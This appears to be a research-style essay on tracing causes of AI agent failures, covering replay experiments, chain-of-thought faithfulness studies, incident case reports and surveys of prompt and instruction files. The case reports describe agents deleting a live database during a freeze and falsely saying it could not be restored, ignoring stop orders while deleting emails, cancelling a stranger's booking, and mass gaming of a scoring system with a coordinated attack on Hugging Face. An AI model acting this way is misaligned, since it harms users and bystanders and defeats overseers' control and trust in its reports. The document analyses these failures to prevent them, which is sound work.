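The trace of the lamp refund shows that the lookup returned the order along with a note that read "Long-standing customer, keep her happy." The agent read the note and then issued the refund. It had also read that the lamp flickered and that the customer was upset. A reader might reasonably suspect that the note influenced the decision, but the trace would show the same sequence of events if the note had made no difference.

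*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that labelling finished traces cannot separate a cause from a coincidence. It cites an analysis which found that agents often failed to verify their work even in successful runs. A developer who read only the failed runs might have blamed every failure on missing verification.

Their own data could be misread in a similar way. In the 9,199 runs they examined where an attack on an agent had succeeded, 84.9% of the attacks had reached the agent through the response of an online service. This figure mostly reflected the test's design, since 84.6% of the test tasks they had labelled delivered the attack that way, so it doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to such responses. After adjusting for the type of attack and of unsafe behaviour, they found no clear difference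 between service responses and local files.

### Replaying the lamp refund

To test the note's effect, the developers can take the stored context of the model call in which the agent decided to pay, including the recorded lookup result, and send it to the same model with the same settings 100 times. They then remove the note, leave everything else unchanged and run the call another 100 times. In a third version they replace the note with a harmless one of similar length, to check whether any note has an effect. They count the refund calls the model writes without executing them, so no money moves.

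Suppose they get these results:

| Context before the decision | Refund calls in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62 |
| Note removed | 9 |
| Note replaced with "Customer prefers email" | 11 |

Removing the note lowers the rate by 53 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 42 to 64. Replacing it with the neutral note has almost the same effect, so the original wording matters. This is good evidence that the original note makes the agent much more likely to pay in this situation.

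These rates don't quite prove that the note caused the original refund, since the agent sometimes pays without it. If they are accurate, at most 9 of every 62 refunds from this context would have happened without the note. The note therefore caused at least 85% of them, probably including the original.

The developers can also use the unchanged version to check the trace itself. If the model had never written a refund call in 100 unchanged runs, they would have to suspect that the original call was a rare accident or that the stored context was incomplete. If the provider has since withdrawn the model, the developers can only test a different one.

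When developers replay a run, they can change where a sentence appears to come from, as well as whether it is present. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers kept a wrong claim the same but changed who appeared to have made it. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared as their own earlier thought. If a trace had stored the words but not their apparent source, developers could not have used it to identify this cause.

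Changing one item at a time can still miss interactions. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which describes a method for finding the step that caused a failure, handles them with Shapley values. A Shapley value is the average effect of adding a part, across all possible orders of adding the parts. In the earlier experiment with the new sentence and the credit tool, the Shapley values are 6 points for the sentence and 7 for the tool, which add up to the full increase. This divides the responsibility consistently, but it hides that most of the increase required both parts.

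### Replaying the rest of a run

Replay becomes harder when the developers want to know how the run would have ended. If the agent now asks a question instead of paying, the old trace contains no answer. *CausalFlow* (2026) therefore replaces one step of a failed run and executes all the later steps again. This requires a copy of the order database and the other tools as they were during the original run.

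The copied data must also fit the edited context. Suppose an agent gave a customer $64 in store credit and then refunded $64. If the developers delete the credit from the context but leave it in the customer's account, they are testing an agent with no record of a credit it gave. This can show how the agent responds to the record of the credit, but to learn what would have happened without the credit, they must also remove it from the account.

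Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a simulated back office for an online shop to run such tests. They selected 62 failed runs, in which agents had mishandled tasks such as compensation for late deliveries. Thirteen other models each read every run and proposed one replacement action. The researchers restored the simulated shop to the state before that action, made the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. They also ran a placebo, in which the agent repeated its original action and then continued five times. The score of a proposed repair is

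success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

As a placebo, the researchers restarted runs at a random step and changed nothing, and the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this comparison, someone who changed an action and saw one successful rerun could easily have credited the change with a recovery that would have happened anyway. The best of the thirteen models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them.

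In one run, the agent had paid compensation but failed to send the customer a complete email. Nine models proposed a better email at step 43. With each of these repairs, the agent succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five for the placebo. Two other models had the agent look up a particular order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five continuations, compared with none for the placebo. Five continuations is a very small sample, but the example shows why a repair can work without identifying the only cause of a failure, or the earliest one. Canale and Soulis give the same caution about their scores.

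A restored copy can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then ran a fixed program instead of a model from each one. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the current position in the pseudo-random number sequence that determined when a tool would fail. When the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original.

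The final result of the task was the same in every case, so comparing outcomes alone would have missed the fault. The experiment involved no model, so it cannot show how much such errors would change an agent's decisions. It is still a strong reason to compare an unchanged replay with the original run before changing anything.

### Asking the agent

The developers could also add the question "Why did you refund this order?" to the stored conversation. Suppose the model answers that it made an exception because the lamp was faulty. That is plausible, but the way a model generates text doesn't ensure that its answer names what made the refund more likely. Agents have sometimes given false reports after incidents.

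The developers can test the agent's answer by replaying the call. They change the customer's complaint, so that the lamp no longer suits her living room instead of flickering, leave the note in place and run the call 100 times. If the model writes 60 refund calls, compared with 62 before, the fault had little or no effect on its decision. In that case, the note in the order record explains the refund better than the agent's reason, even though an employee might have given the same reason.

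Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text deserves more weight than an answer to a later question because it is part of the context when the model chooses its action and can influence that choice. However, many commercial services withhold the raw reasoning, and the steps they display are prepared explanations, according to a column on the Japanese technology site @IT. A shop that stores these explanations should not label them as the model's reasoning.

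### Whether stated reasoning names the real cue

Researchers usually use hints to test faithfulness, meaning how well a model's stated reasoning reflects what produced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. The share of these switches where the reasoning mentions the hint is a measure of faithfulness.

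*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models mention in their reasoning a hint that they used to reach an answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In most cases, someone who read only the reasoning would not have learned what had changed the answer.

Another kind of test alters the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an early experiment on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

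*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied a related test to 16 newer models by removing one step of the reasoning at a time. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, removing a step changed the answer less than 18% of the time on tests of sentiment and mathematics. In o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained specifically to reason, it changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, but only 24% of the time on medical questions. The paper calls reasoning "decorative" when the answer rarely depends on it. That may be too harsh, because a step can describe a real reason and still be unnecessary if another step contains the same information.

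Reasoning can also mislead by what it emphasises. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied models that were supposed to stay faithful to a source text but sometimes overrode it. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning on one set of sources, the model openly argued for departing from the text, for example because it considered the text misinformation. When GPT-4o failed, it typically discussed the document's structure without mentioning that it was departing from the text.

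A reader could learn more from Claude's reasoning, but only if they also had the instructions. Without them, the argument looks like responsible caution, and the reader can't tell that the model had a different task. Someone reviewing the refund agent's reasoning likewise needs the policy it was supposed to follow.

### How much weight to give it

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that a chain of thought may be highly informative even when it is "unfaithful" by the usual tests. The hint experiments support this more than they first seem to, because a simple hint can change an answer without any written reasoning, whereas a model working through a difficult problem may need to write down the intermediate steps. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* also found that models almost always stayed faithful to the source when they had explicitly reasoned towards doing so.

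Other researchers object to treating the reasoning text as a record of what caused a model's behaviour. *Lie to Me* points out that the safety value of monitoring this text depends on whether it faithfully represents the model's reasoning, and the hint results show that it often does not. The value of monitoring may also change between models. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that reasoning had become harder to monitor in its newest model.

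These positions are compatible if one treats what the reasoning includes differently from what it omits. If the refund agent writes "The return is late, but I will pay because of the note", the shop has good reason to stop the payment and investigate the note, but if the reasoning never mentions a child's birthday, the shop cannot conclude that birthdays have no influence. Most of these experiments used single questions rather than agents with tools, so the shop should not apply their percentages to refund decisions, although the difference between stated and missing reasons is likely to hold more widely.

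In the lamp case, the shop's incident report could state as fact that the agent read the note and paid $40 on day 31, because the trace and the payment records match. It could add that removing the note in a replay of that decision, with the same configuration, lowered the rate of refund calls from 62% to 9%. The report should present the agent's claim that it paid because the lamp was faulty as a hypothesis, along with the result of the replay that tested it.

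## Case reports: unexpected actions and what combined to cause them

The shop could investigate the lamp refund with a full trace and hundreds of replays. Outsiders who want to explain a publicly reported agent failure usually have only a few screenshots, the user's account and a company statement. This evidence can show that an unexpected action happened, and often which parts of the agent were involved, but rarely how much each part contributed.

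For each case, we ask what the model, the prompt, the tools, the harness and the runtime data each contributed, and whether the harm would still have happened without one of those contributions. Only replaying the case with that part changed can properly test an answer to the second question, so the answers below are mostly judgements.

Some odd behaviour has a single, ordinary cause. In February 2026 the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths reined in Olive, its customer-service assistant, which had claimed to be human. According to AFP's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026), Woolworths said an employee had written some of Olive's responses about birthdays several years earlier to make Olive seem more personal. The company deleted them after customers complained. This was not emergent behaviour, because anyone who read the script could have predicted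 the remarks. The refund agent's store credit for customers who mention a child's birthday might look similar from outside, but no line in that system specifies it. An investigator should therefore look for a scripted line or a simple defect before considering how the parts interact.

### The Replit agent and the code freeze

Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs apps for people who may not be programmers. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with it. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything further. On the ninth day the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr. The app was only a demonstration, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* points out, but the data were real.

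Lemkin's prompts told the agent not to change anything, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters among these instructions. However, nothing in the harness enforced them, and SaaStr says a true freeze was impossible within Replit's architecture at the time. The agent also had no mode in which a user could discuss plans without letting it change the app.

The agent's commands could reach the live data because Replit used one database for previewing, testing and running an app, which Lemkin had not realised. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible", and his team began giving each app separate databases for development and live use. With separate databases, the same command would have destroyed only test data. The agent would still have broken the freeze, and SaaStr doubts that Replit's new planning mode enforces a freeze.

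We know less about why the model wrote the command. SaaStr reports that the agent "panicked" when database queries returned nothing. That word comes from the agent's own explanation, which Tom's Hardware also reports, so this account is only a hypothesis. A trace could confirm that the queries returned nothing, and a replay with normal results could test whether the empty results made the deletion more likely. The trace would also show whether all eleven warnings were still in the context after more than 100 hours of work. Lemkin could see that he had typed them, but he couldn't see what the harness passed to the model.

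In a separate failure, the agent then falsely told Lemkin that it could not restore the database. The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on this feature, which Replit has since provided. Better documentation might have prevented the false statement without saving the data, but separate databases would not have prevented it.

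SaaStr treats the statement as a lie, but a model that lacks information can produce a confident falsehood without trying to deceive. Accounts also differ on some details. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) writes that the agent invented four thousand user records to cover the damage, but SaaStr's list of what went wrong doesn't mention them. NDTV reported that Masad promised a post-mortem to establish exactly what had happened.

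### The email agent that kept deleting

OpenClaw is an open-source harness that people can run on their own computers with a model of their choice. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to," but the agent began deleting messages.

Willison (2026), a programmer's weblog, reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshots. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop, and at 6:03, in capital letters, to stop again. The agent kept running commands, one of which included a comment about looping until everything old was gone. Yue ran to the computer and ended the processes there. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she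 lost hundreds of emails, while Fortune (2026) reports that she lost her entire inbox.

Yue blamed compaction, the step in which a harness replaces earlier messages with a summary. She said her large inbox triggered compaction and the summary left out her instruction. If so, the model chose its next actions from a context that no longer contained the ban.

This is plausible, and there is some evidence for it. The same workflow had run for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble. But the real inbox must have differed in more than size, and this was a single run. CoClaw, an anonymous website about OpenClaw, notes that nothing in the public record independently confirms that compaction removed the instruction. Another possible cause is a leftover instruction to "be proactive". Yue had deleted every one she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

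Compaction also can't fully explain why the agent ignored her later messages. She sent them while the deletions were under way, so they were recent. The harness may have held them until the run ended, in which case the model never received them and a better model would have made no difference. Or the model may have received them and continued regardless. Yue's screenshots fit both explanations, but the contexts of the model calls after 6:01 would show which is correct.

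Afterwards the agent wrote that it had violated Yue's instruction. It could have inferred this from her complaint, so the admission does not show that the instruction was in the context during the deletions. The agent also wrote that it had saved a rule to its memory requiring it to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. A saved rule may survive compaction better than a chat message does, but the model can still fail to follow it. If the harness had blocked every deletion until Yue approved it, no emails would have been deleted without her approval, whether or not the instruction survived.

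### The AWS outage

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, had an outage. The *Financial Times* later linked it to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to GeekWire, four unnamed people told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes to a system, and that the agent had decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours.

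Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and not AI. It said a role, meaning a set of permissions, was misconfigured, and argued that the same could have happened with any developer tool or with manual changes. The outage affected one service, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer enquiries about it.

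These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon's statement does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. If the newspaper's sources are right, the outage required both a role that allowed the deletion and an agent that chose it. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion, and if Kiro had chosen a less drastic repair, the overly broad role might have gone unnoticed.

The harness is harder to assess. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, an AWS spokesperson said that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before any action, and that users configure what it may do. Someone may therefore have changed the default or approved the deletion. One of the newspaper's sources, quoted in PC Gamer, said that the engineers let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", so they probably did not review the deletion carefully.

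TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS never made its internal report on the cause public. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the engineers asked Kiro to do or what it read before it acted. Those details affect how to judge the model's choice, because deleting and rebuilding an environment can be a reasonable repair on a test system but looks worse if the context showed that customers were using this one.

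Pressure on the engineers may also have played a part. Huang writes that, a few weeks earlier, Amazon had set its engineers a target of doing at least 80% of each week's work with its AI coding tool. The target is not in any of the agent's five parts, but it could affect how closely people check the agent's proposals. Amazon has since required a colleague to review access to live systems.

The *Financial Times* also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The cause is not clear from the public statements.

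### The gym waitlist

On 10 August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on a man named Andrew who had asked an OpenClaw agent to book him into gym classes. The agent was running on Claude Opus 4.6, according to a later post by Willison. It found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent reported that it had cancelled the booking of the person in first place, and that Andrew was now third.

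The agent wrote that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and that it had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1". Because the system was live, the test cancelled a real reservation. Andrew told the agent to undo the cancellation, but it could not.

The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that the booking system checked the user's identity when someone made a reservation or joined a waitlist, but not when someone was removed from one. The agent could therefore remove the stranger, but the system blocked it from putting them back. This comes close to a controlled comparison within one incident, because the same agent made both kinds of request on the same system.

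Reports differ on the order of events. The Next Web places the cancellation before Andrew's question about the waitlist, while Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* places it afterwards. If the agent acted first, it harmed a stranger without any request about the waitlist. If Andrew asked first, his wording may have contributed, because "Can you move me to the top?" can reasonably be read as either a request for information or a request to do it. The security researcher Florian Roth goes further and argues that Andrew had asked for something no legitimate feature could provide.

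The evidence also comes almost entirely from one person. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and he later deleted his own blog post about the incident. Engadget received no answer from Anthropic or the developer of the booking software for its article *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government intelligence and security agency, issued a notice the day after the ABC report. In it, ASD (2026) calls the incident an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves an objective in a way that conflicts with what the user meant. But the notice takes its facts from the ABC report, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

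### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented incident of 2026 began in July, when OpenAI gave agents a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym, each in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task, and that they then worked for days to get the scoring system to accept it. Some tasks were impossible to solve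 as intended, and some safeguards were switched off or did not work. Both conditions probably contributed, but the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model involved, so they could not rerun its decisions with either one changed.

### Three explanations of the same failures

People tend to explain such incidents in one of three ways: the model behaved badly, nobody had given it the rule it needed, or it had too many permissions. These explanations lead to different remedies, so it matters how well each fits the cases.

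| Part | Replit | Email agent | AWS | Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Deleted a database during a freeze | Deleted emails, possibly without the ban in its context | Chose to delete and recreate, according to unnamed sources | Cancelled a stranger's booking as a "test" |
| Prompt | Repeated ban on changes | Ban on acting before approval | Unknown | No known rule about other people's bookings |
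| Tools | Commands that reached live data | Commands that could delete emails | A role with too much access | A booking system that let anyone cancel |
| Harness | Could not enforce the freeze | Probably dropped the ban, and did not stop when told | Asked for approval by default, but this did not prevent the deletion | Let the agent cancel without asking |
| Runtime data | Empty query results, by the agent's account | A very large inbox | Unknown | A waitlist with three people ahead of the user |

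Of the four cases, Replit gives the strongest reason to blame the model, because Lemkin had clearly forbidden what the agent did. The Hugging Face incident also supports this explanation, because some agents reportedly acknowledged in messages that their conduct was harmful or outside their task and carried on, according to Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy. But the explanation depends on the model having received the relevant instruction, which is uncertain for the email agent. It also implies that a better model would have acted differently in the same situation. Someone could test this by giving several models a copy of Lemkin's app, the same warnings and the same empty query results. Until this is tested, blaming the model describes what happened more than it explains it.

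The missing-rule explanation fits the gym case best. In TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class*, the editor Graham Barlow argues that agents cheat because nobody has told them what counts as cheating. He now ends his prompts by asking the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user, leave other people's bookings alone and ask before doing anything irreversible. These instructions would probably have made the cancellation less likely. Yang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, as models met requirements more often when the prompt stated them.

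However, Barlow wrote his safeguard after learning what had gone wrong, and Andrew would have needed it beforehand. A column on @IT explains why it is difficult to write such a safeguard in advance. Developers do not list the means an agent may choose, so any action its tools allow remains an option unless someone has forbidden it. The agent can depart from what people intended without violating any instruction. A broad rule such as Barlow's first clause covers more of these actions than a list of specific bans, but it leaves the model to decide what an ordinary user would do.

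Missing rules do not explain the Replit deletion. In the email case, Yue wrote the necessary rule, but it may have been missing from the harness's summary by the time the model deleted anything. Writing the rule more forcefully might achieve nothing if the harness still left it out.

Excessive permission fits every case in the table. Thoughtworks writes that "a prompt is not a control" and recommends limits that the agent cannot rewrite, including restricted credentials, approved tools and a reliable way to stop it. Verdict likewise argues that a customer service agent shouldn't be able to issue refunds outside defined limits.

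Excessive access explains these cases so well partly because it fits any case in which an agent causes harm, since the agent must have been able to cause it. Access also doesn't explain why the harm occurred when it did. The email agent could presumably delete messages throughout the weeks when it behaved well on the test inbox, and Replit's agent had access to live data for eight days before it deleted any. Something other than access must have changed, such as the size of the inbox or the results of a query.

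Developers can often prevent harm, however, without explaining the timing. If the agent can't delete live data, they don't need to know which circumstances would have led it to try. But many agents need dangerous permissions to be useful. The refund agent has to be able to pay refunds, so the shop can only narrow the permission, for example by having code check the date and the amount before each payment.

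Huang argues instead that people authorise a task, but the system checks individual operations, and the harm appears in the combined outcome. An approval record might therefore list 47 permitted steps without showing their combined effect. The refund agent could fail this way by refunding two $120 items from one order or by adding $64 in store credit to a $64 refund.

Huang's examples support the argument less well. In the Replit case, the deletion was harmful in itself, and a check on destructive commands could have caught it without understanding the overall outcome. The same is true of deleting an AWS environment, and the gym agent needed only one cancellation to remove the stranger. The email case fits better, because deleting hundreds of old messages is unusual even though deleting one is routine. Checks on the right individual operations would still have prevented most of these failures.

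### Several necessary causes

The argument between Amazon and the *Financial Times* shows why such disputes can continue even when people agree on most of the facts. If the outage required both the wide role and Kiro's decision to delete, removing either would have prevented it, so each side can correctly say it has found a necessary cause. But finding one necessary cause does not rule out another, so Amazon's phrase "not AI" is too strong, as would be a headline that blamed only the agent.

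Responsibility is as hard to divide here as it was between the new sentence and the store-credit tool in the refund agent experiment. A case report provides even less evidence than that experiment because it contains only the combination that failed.

Developers can still choose between remedies without settling which cause was most important, by comparing how reliably each remedy works and how much effort it takes. Correcting the AWS role would block every attempt at that deletion, whatever the prompt or the model. A warning in the prompt would only make attempts less likely, but it takes almost no effort to add and might also discourage harmful actions that the role still permits.

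Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer quoted by The Next Web on the gym case, points out that software cannot be legally liable. He says the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model or the operator of the booking system might be. A court choosing among them would consider what the user had authorised and which risks people could have foreseen, and neither depends only on which change would have prevented the cancellation.

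### Selected cases and missing counts

Incidents become public because they are dramatic, embarrassing or funny. Verdict's examples include an Anthropic agent that ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away stock and bought a PlayStation and a live fish. An agent that quietly gives store credit to the wrong customers for a year is less likely to be reported, even if it costs more. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent failures that involve sudden, visible destruction.

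Nearly everyone who described these cases also had an interest in them. Amazon sells Kiro to the customers who read its rebuttal. Lemkin runs a business that publishes advice for software companies, and Masad had promised to refund him. Thoughtworks uses the Hugging Face attack to introduce its own framework for governing agents. OpenAI decided how long METR's investigators could stay and what they could examine. The accounts may still be true, but a statement that goes against its author's interest deserves more weight. Examples are Lemkin's admission that he had not realised the databases were shared and Yue's description of her own "rookie mistake".

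Many reports of an incident add little if they all rely on the same person. Within a day, dozens of outlets had repeated a single ABC story about the gym incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, uses the word "reportedly" in its entry on the Replit deletion. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), which the database collects, also presents the deletion as Lemkin's claim.

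The most serious gap is the lack of any count of runs in which nothing went wrong. One deleted database would mean a rate of 0.1% of apps if Replit's agent had worked on 1,000 apps with shared databases, and 0.0001% if it had worked on a million. Lemkin's account is equally compatible with both. Counting the known incidents wouldn't give the rate either, because nobody knows how many users lost data and never wrote about it.

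Identifying causes requires comparing failures with uneventful runs, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp's warning about failed traces applies to published cases too. Even if every published case of deletion involved a long conversation, most successful runs might also involve one.

One well-documented case can refute a claim that something never happens. Yue's experience shows that an agent may not wait for approval even when its user has told it to, whatever the exact cause and however rare the failure. Before February 2026, a developer might have written that such an instruction would make the agent wait.

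### Using the cases to test the refund agent

The shop can turn each incident into a test of its own agent, with payments switched off. For the email case, a test customer could write "Don't refund me yet, I may want an exchange" and continue the conversation until the harness replaces the early messages with a summary. The developers would count how often the agent tries to issue the refund anyway. They could also send "Stop" halfway through a run and check the trace to see whether the message reached the model before its next action.

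A test could imitate the empty queries in Lemkin's account by having the lookup tool return nothing for an order that exists. The agent should pass the case to an employee or ask the customer to check the order number, and should not invent a delivery date. A test based on the gym case could have a customer ask whether a refund is possible without requesting one. If the agent issues the refund at once, it has treated a question as an instruction.

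The gym case also suggests a check that a developer can do without a model, by reading the code of the refund function. The function might accept the number of someone else's order, because the code limits only the total paid on each order. If it does, the developer can make the code compare the order's owner with the logged-in customer.

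## Surveys and audits: what developers write down and what they publish

Surveys and audits take a sample of projects, people or products and count the same thing in each. They can show, for example, how often developers explain a change to a prompt, or how many companies publish safety tests of their agents. Case reports cannot show what developers normally do, because each one starts from a failure that somebody noticed.

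Most of these counts suggest that documentation is sparse, but they measure different things. Studies of code repositories can't establish what developers intended beyond what they wrote. Survey results depend on which practitioners respond. Audits of public documents measure what companies disclose, which may be much less than they know.

### Changes to prompts

A repository stores the past versions of a project's files. When developers save a change, called a commit, they attach a short message that can describe what changed and why. Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) used these records in *Prompting in the Wild* to track prompts up to August 2024 in popular open-source Python projects with at least ten contributors. They found 1,262 changed prompts in 243 of these projects.

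Additions made up 30.1% of developers' changes to their prompts, and removals only 8.8%. Most of the rest were modifications or rewordings. Of the 942 changes to a specific part of a prompt, 60.4% concerned the detailed instructions and constraints, and only two concerned the core task. A shop following this pattern would leave its sentence about handling refund requests unchanged but keep adding rules about late returns, sale items and damaged parcels.

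The reasons for the changes were much harder to find. Of 931 commit messages, 204 (21.9%) mentioned a change to a prompt. Of those, 142 contained only a general phrase such as "Update prompts", and the other 62, about 7% of all the messages, described what had changed or why.

The researchers counted only commit messages, so developers may have explained some changes elsewhere, such as in code comments or discussions. A language model picked out the 204 messages and may have missed others. Without a matching figure for ordinary code, we can't tell whether developers explain changes to prompts less often than changes to code.

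Rules that developers add over time can also contradict older ones. One prompt asked for chapters that were "not short" and later contained the instruction "Keep it short!" A language model flagged 205 changes as possible inconsistencies, and two of the researchers confirmed 15 of them. Those 15 amount to about 1% of the changed prompts, but nobody checked what the model did not flag.

The researchers then tried to test whether prompt changes had their intended effect. They began with 101 projects whose commit messages documented a prompt change, but could run suitable tests in only seven. Many projects had no tests for the parts that used the model, and many prompts contained values that exist only at run time, such as a user's input or the result of a database query. The model's responses changed as the developers had intended in four of the seven projects, did not change in two, and changed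 in an unintended way in one.

Seven projects are too few to estimate how often prompt changes work. It is more informative that the researchers had the code and a stated intention for each of the other 94 projects but could not check whether the code matched the intention. Many of the projects were simpler applications rather than agents, and practices may have improved since 2024.

### Instruction files for coding agents

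Instruction files such as AGENTS.md are the closest thing to a public collection of system prompts. For *Agent READMEs* (2025), Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues collected 2,303 of these files from 1,925 repositories that used Claude Code, OpenAI Codex or GitHub Copilot. The median length ranged from 336 words for Codex to 535 for Copilot.

Developers revise these files often. Depending on the tool, between 59% and 67% of the files had changed in more than one commit, typically at intervals of one to three days. The researchers read 100 of the later commits and found that 92 altered the instructions. They recorded additions in 66 commits, but only 19 removals.

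Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues think that developers add rules as they meet new requirements, because a developer debugging a prompt would make several changes within an hour or two. This is plausible, but they didn't ask the developers. Debugging could also be slower than that, since a developer might need a day of ordinary work to discover that a new rule had failed.

Two people independently sorted the instructions in 332 of the files into 16 categories, and a third resolved their disagreements.

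| Kind of instruction | Share of files |
|---|---|
| How to run tests | 75.9% |
| Implementation details, such as code style | 70.8% |
| Architecture of the software | 68.1% |
| The agent's role and behaviour, or links to other AI tools | 24.1% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |

Most of this text describes the project the agent works on. Only about a quarter of the files contained anything about the agent's role or how it should behave, which is the category closest to intended logic.

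The low figure for security does not mean that the other 85% of projects neglected it, because, as the researchers point out, developers may rely on code review or automatic scanners instead. The refund agent shows how such a gap can mislead. Its ban on overpayment is in the refund function's code, so someone counting the rules in its system prompt would record the ban as missing, although it is the only one of the shop's rules that the model cannot break.

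Developers do not always write the text themselves. One file in the collection includes a request that AI agents update it whenever they learn something that future tasks might need. If an agent adds a rule this way and nobody reviews it, the file contains an instruction that no person intended.

Two projects in the study also show how far a written rule can be from a description of behaviour. Both added a rule that code must be indented by four spaces, which a program can check on every line. In one project, the share of the agent's lines that broke the rule fell from 60.8% to 11.0%, and in the other from 20.2% to 7.6%. Two cases cannot prove that the rule caused the improvement. But someone who read the first project's file as a description of the agent's code would still have been wrong about one line in nine. (Whether such files help agents complete their tasks is a separate question,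 and Khatri detected no benefit for correctness.)

In *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026) studied everything developers can store in a repository to configure a coding agent, not just instruction files. They found such files in 2,853 of 32,564 established software projects, or about 9%. They identified eight configuration mechanisms, from plain instructions to hooks, which are scripts that run at fixed points in the agent's work.

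Plain instruction files were the most common configuration and often a project's only one. For each of the four tools with enough projects to judge, fewer than 20% of projects used hooks, which run regardless of what the model outputs. Most of the logic these developers recorded for their agents is in a form the agents may fail to follow.

Ge and colleagues caution that a file's presence does not show that anyone uses it. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) provides a larger collection for study, with 15,591 configuration items from 4,738 repositories. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examines plan files, which may come closer to recording intentions because each one describes a specific task that a developer wants an agent to do.

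All of these studies rely on repositories, so they cannot identify an unwritten meaning, such as the support manager's view that the $200 limit applies to whole orders.

### Skill files and their missing examples

A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. The agent follows its main file, and people read the same file to decide whether to install the skill. In *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications*, Wen (2026) examined whether 878 cybersecurity skills gave readers enough information to know what to expect.

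Wen wrote a program that searched each file for four kinds of information. It found the inputs or tools that the skill needs in 92.1% of files, the form of its output in 63.0%, its limits in 51.4% and an example in 19.0%. Only 20 files, or 2.3%, had all four. About 50 files would have had all four if they had occurred independently, so authors who included one kind of information were not generally more likely to include the rest.

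The percentages are approximate because the program looked for typical headings and phrases, and nobody compared its results with a human reading. It would count a section headed "Usage" as an example even if the section was useless, and would miss a limit described in unusual words.

Wen also tried to set up a simple check for each of six skills that detect suspicious network traffic. This was easy for one skill because its file contained a sample of the expected output. For the other five, Wen had to look in the code for details such as the command to run or the names of the output fields. The skills' developers could have copied these details into the files in a few minutes.

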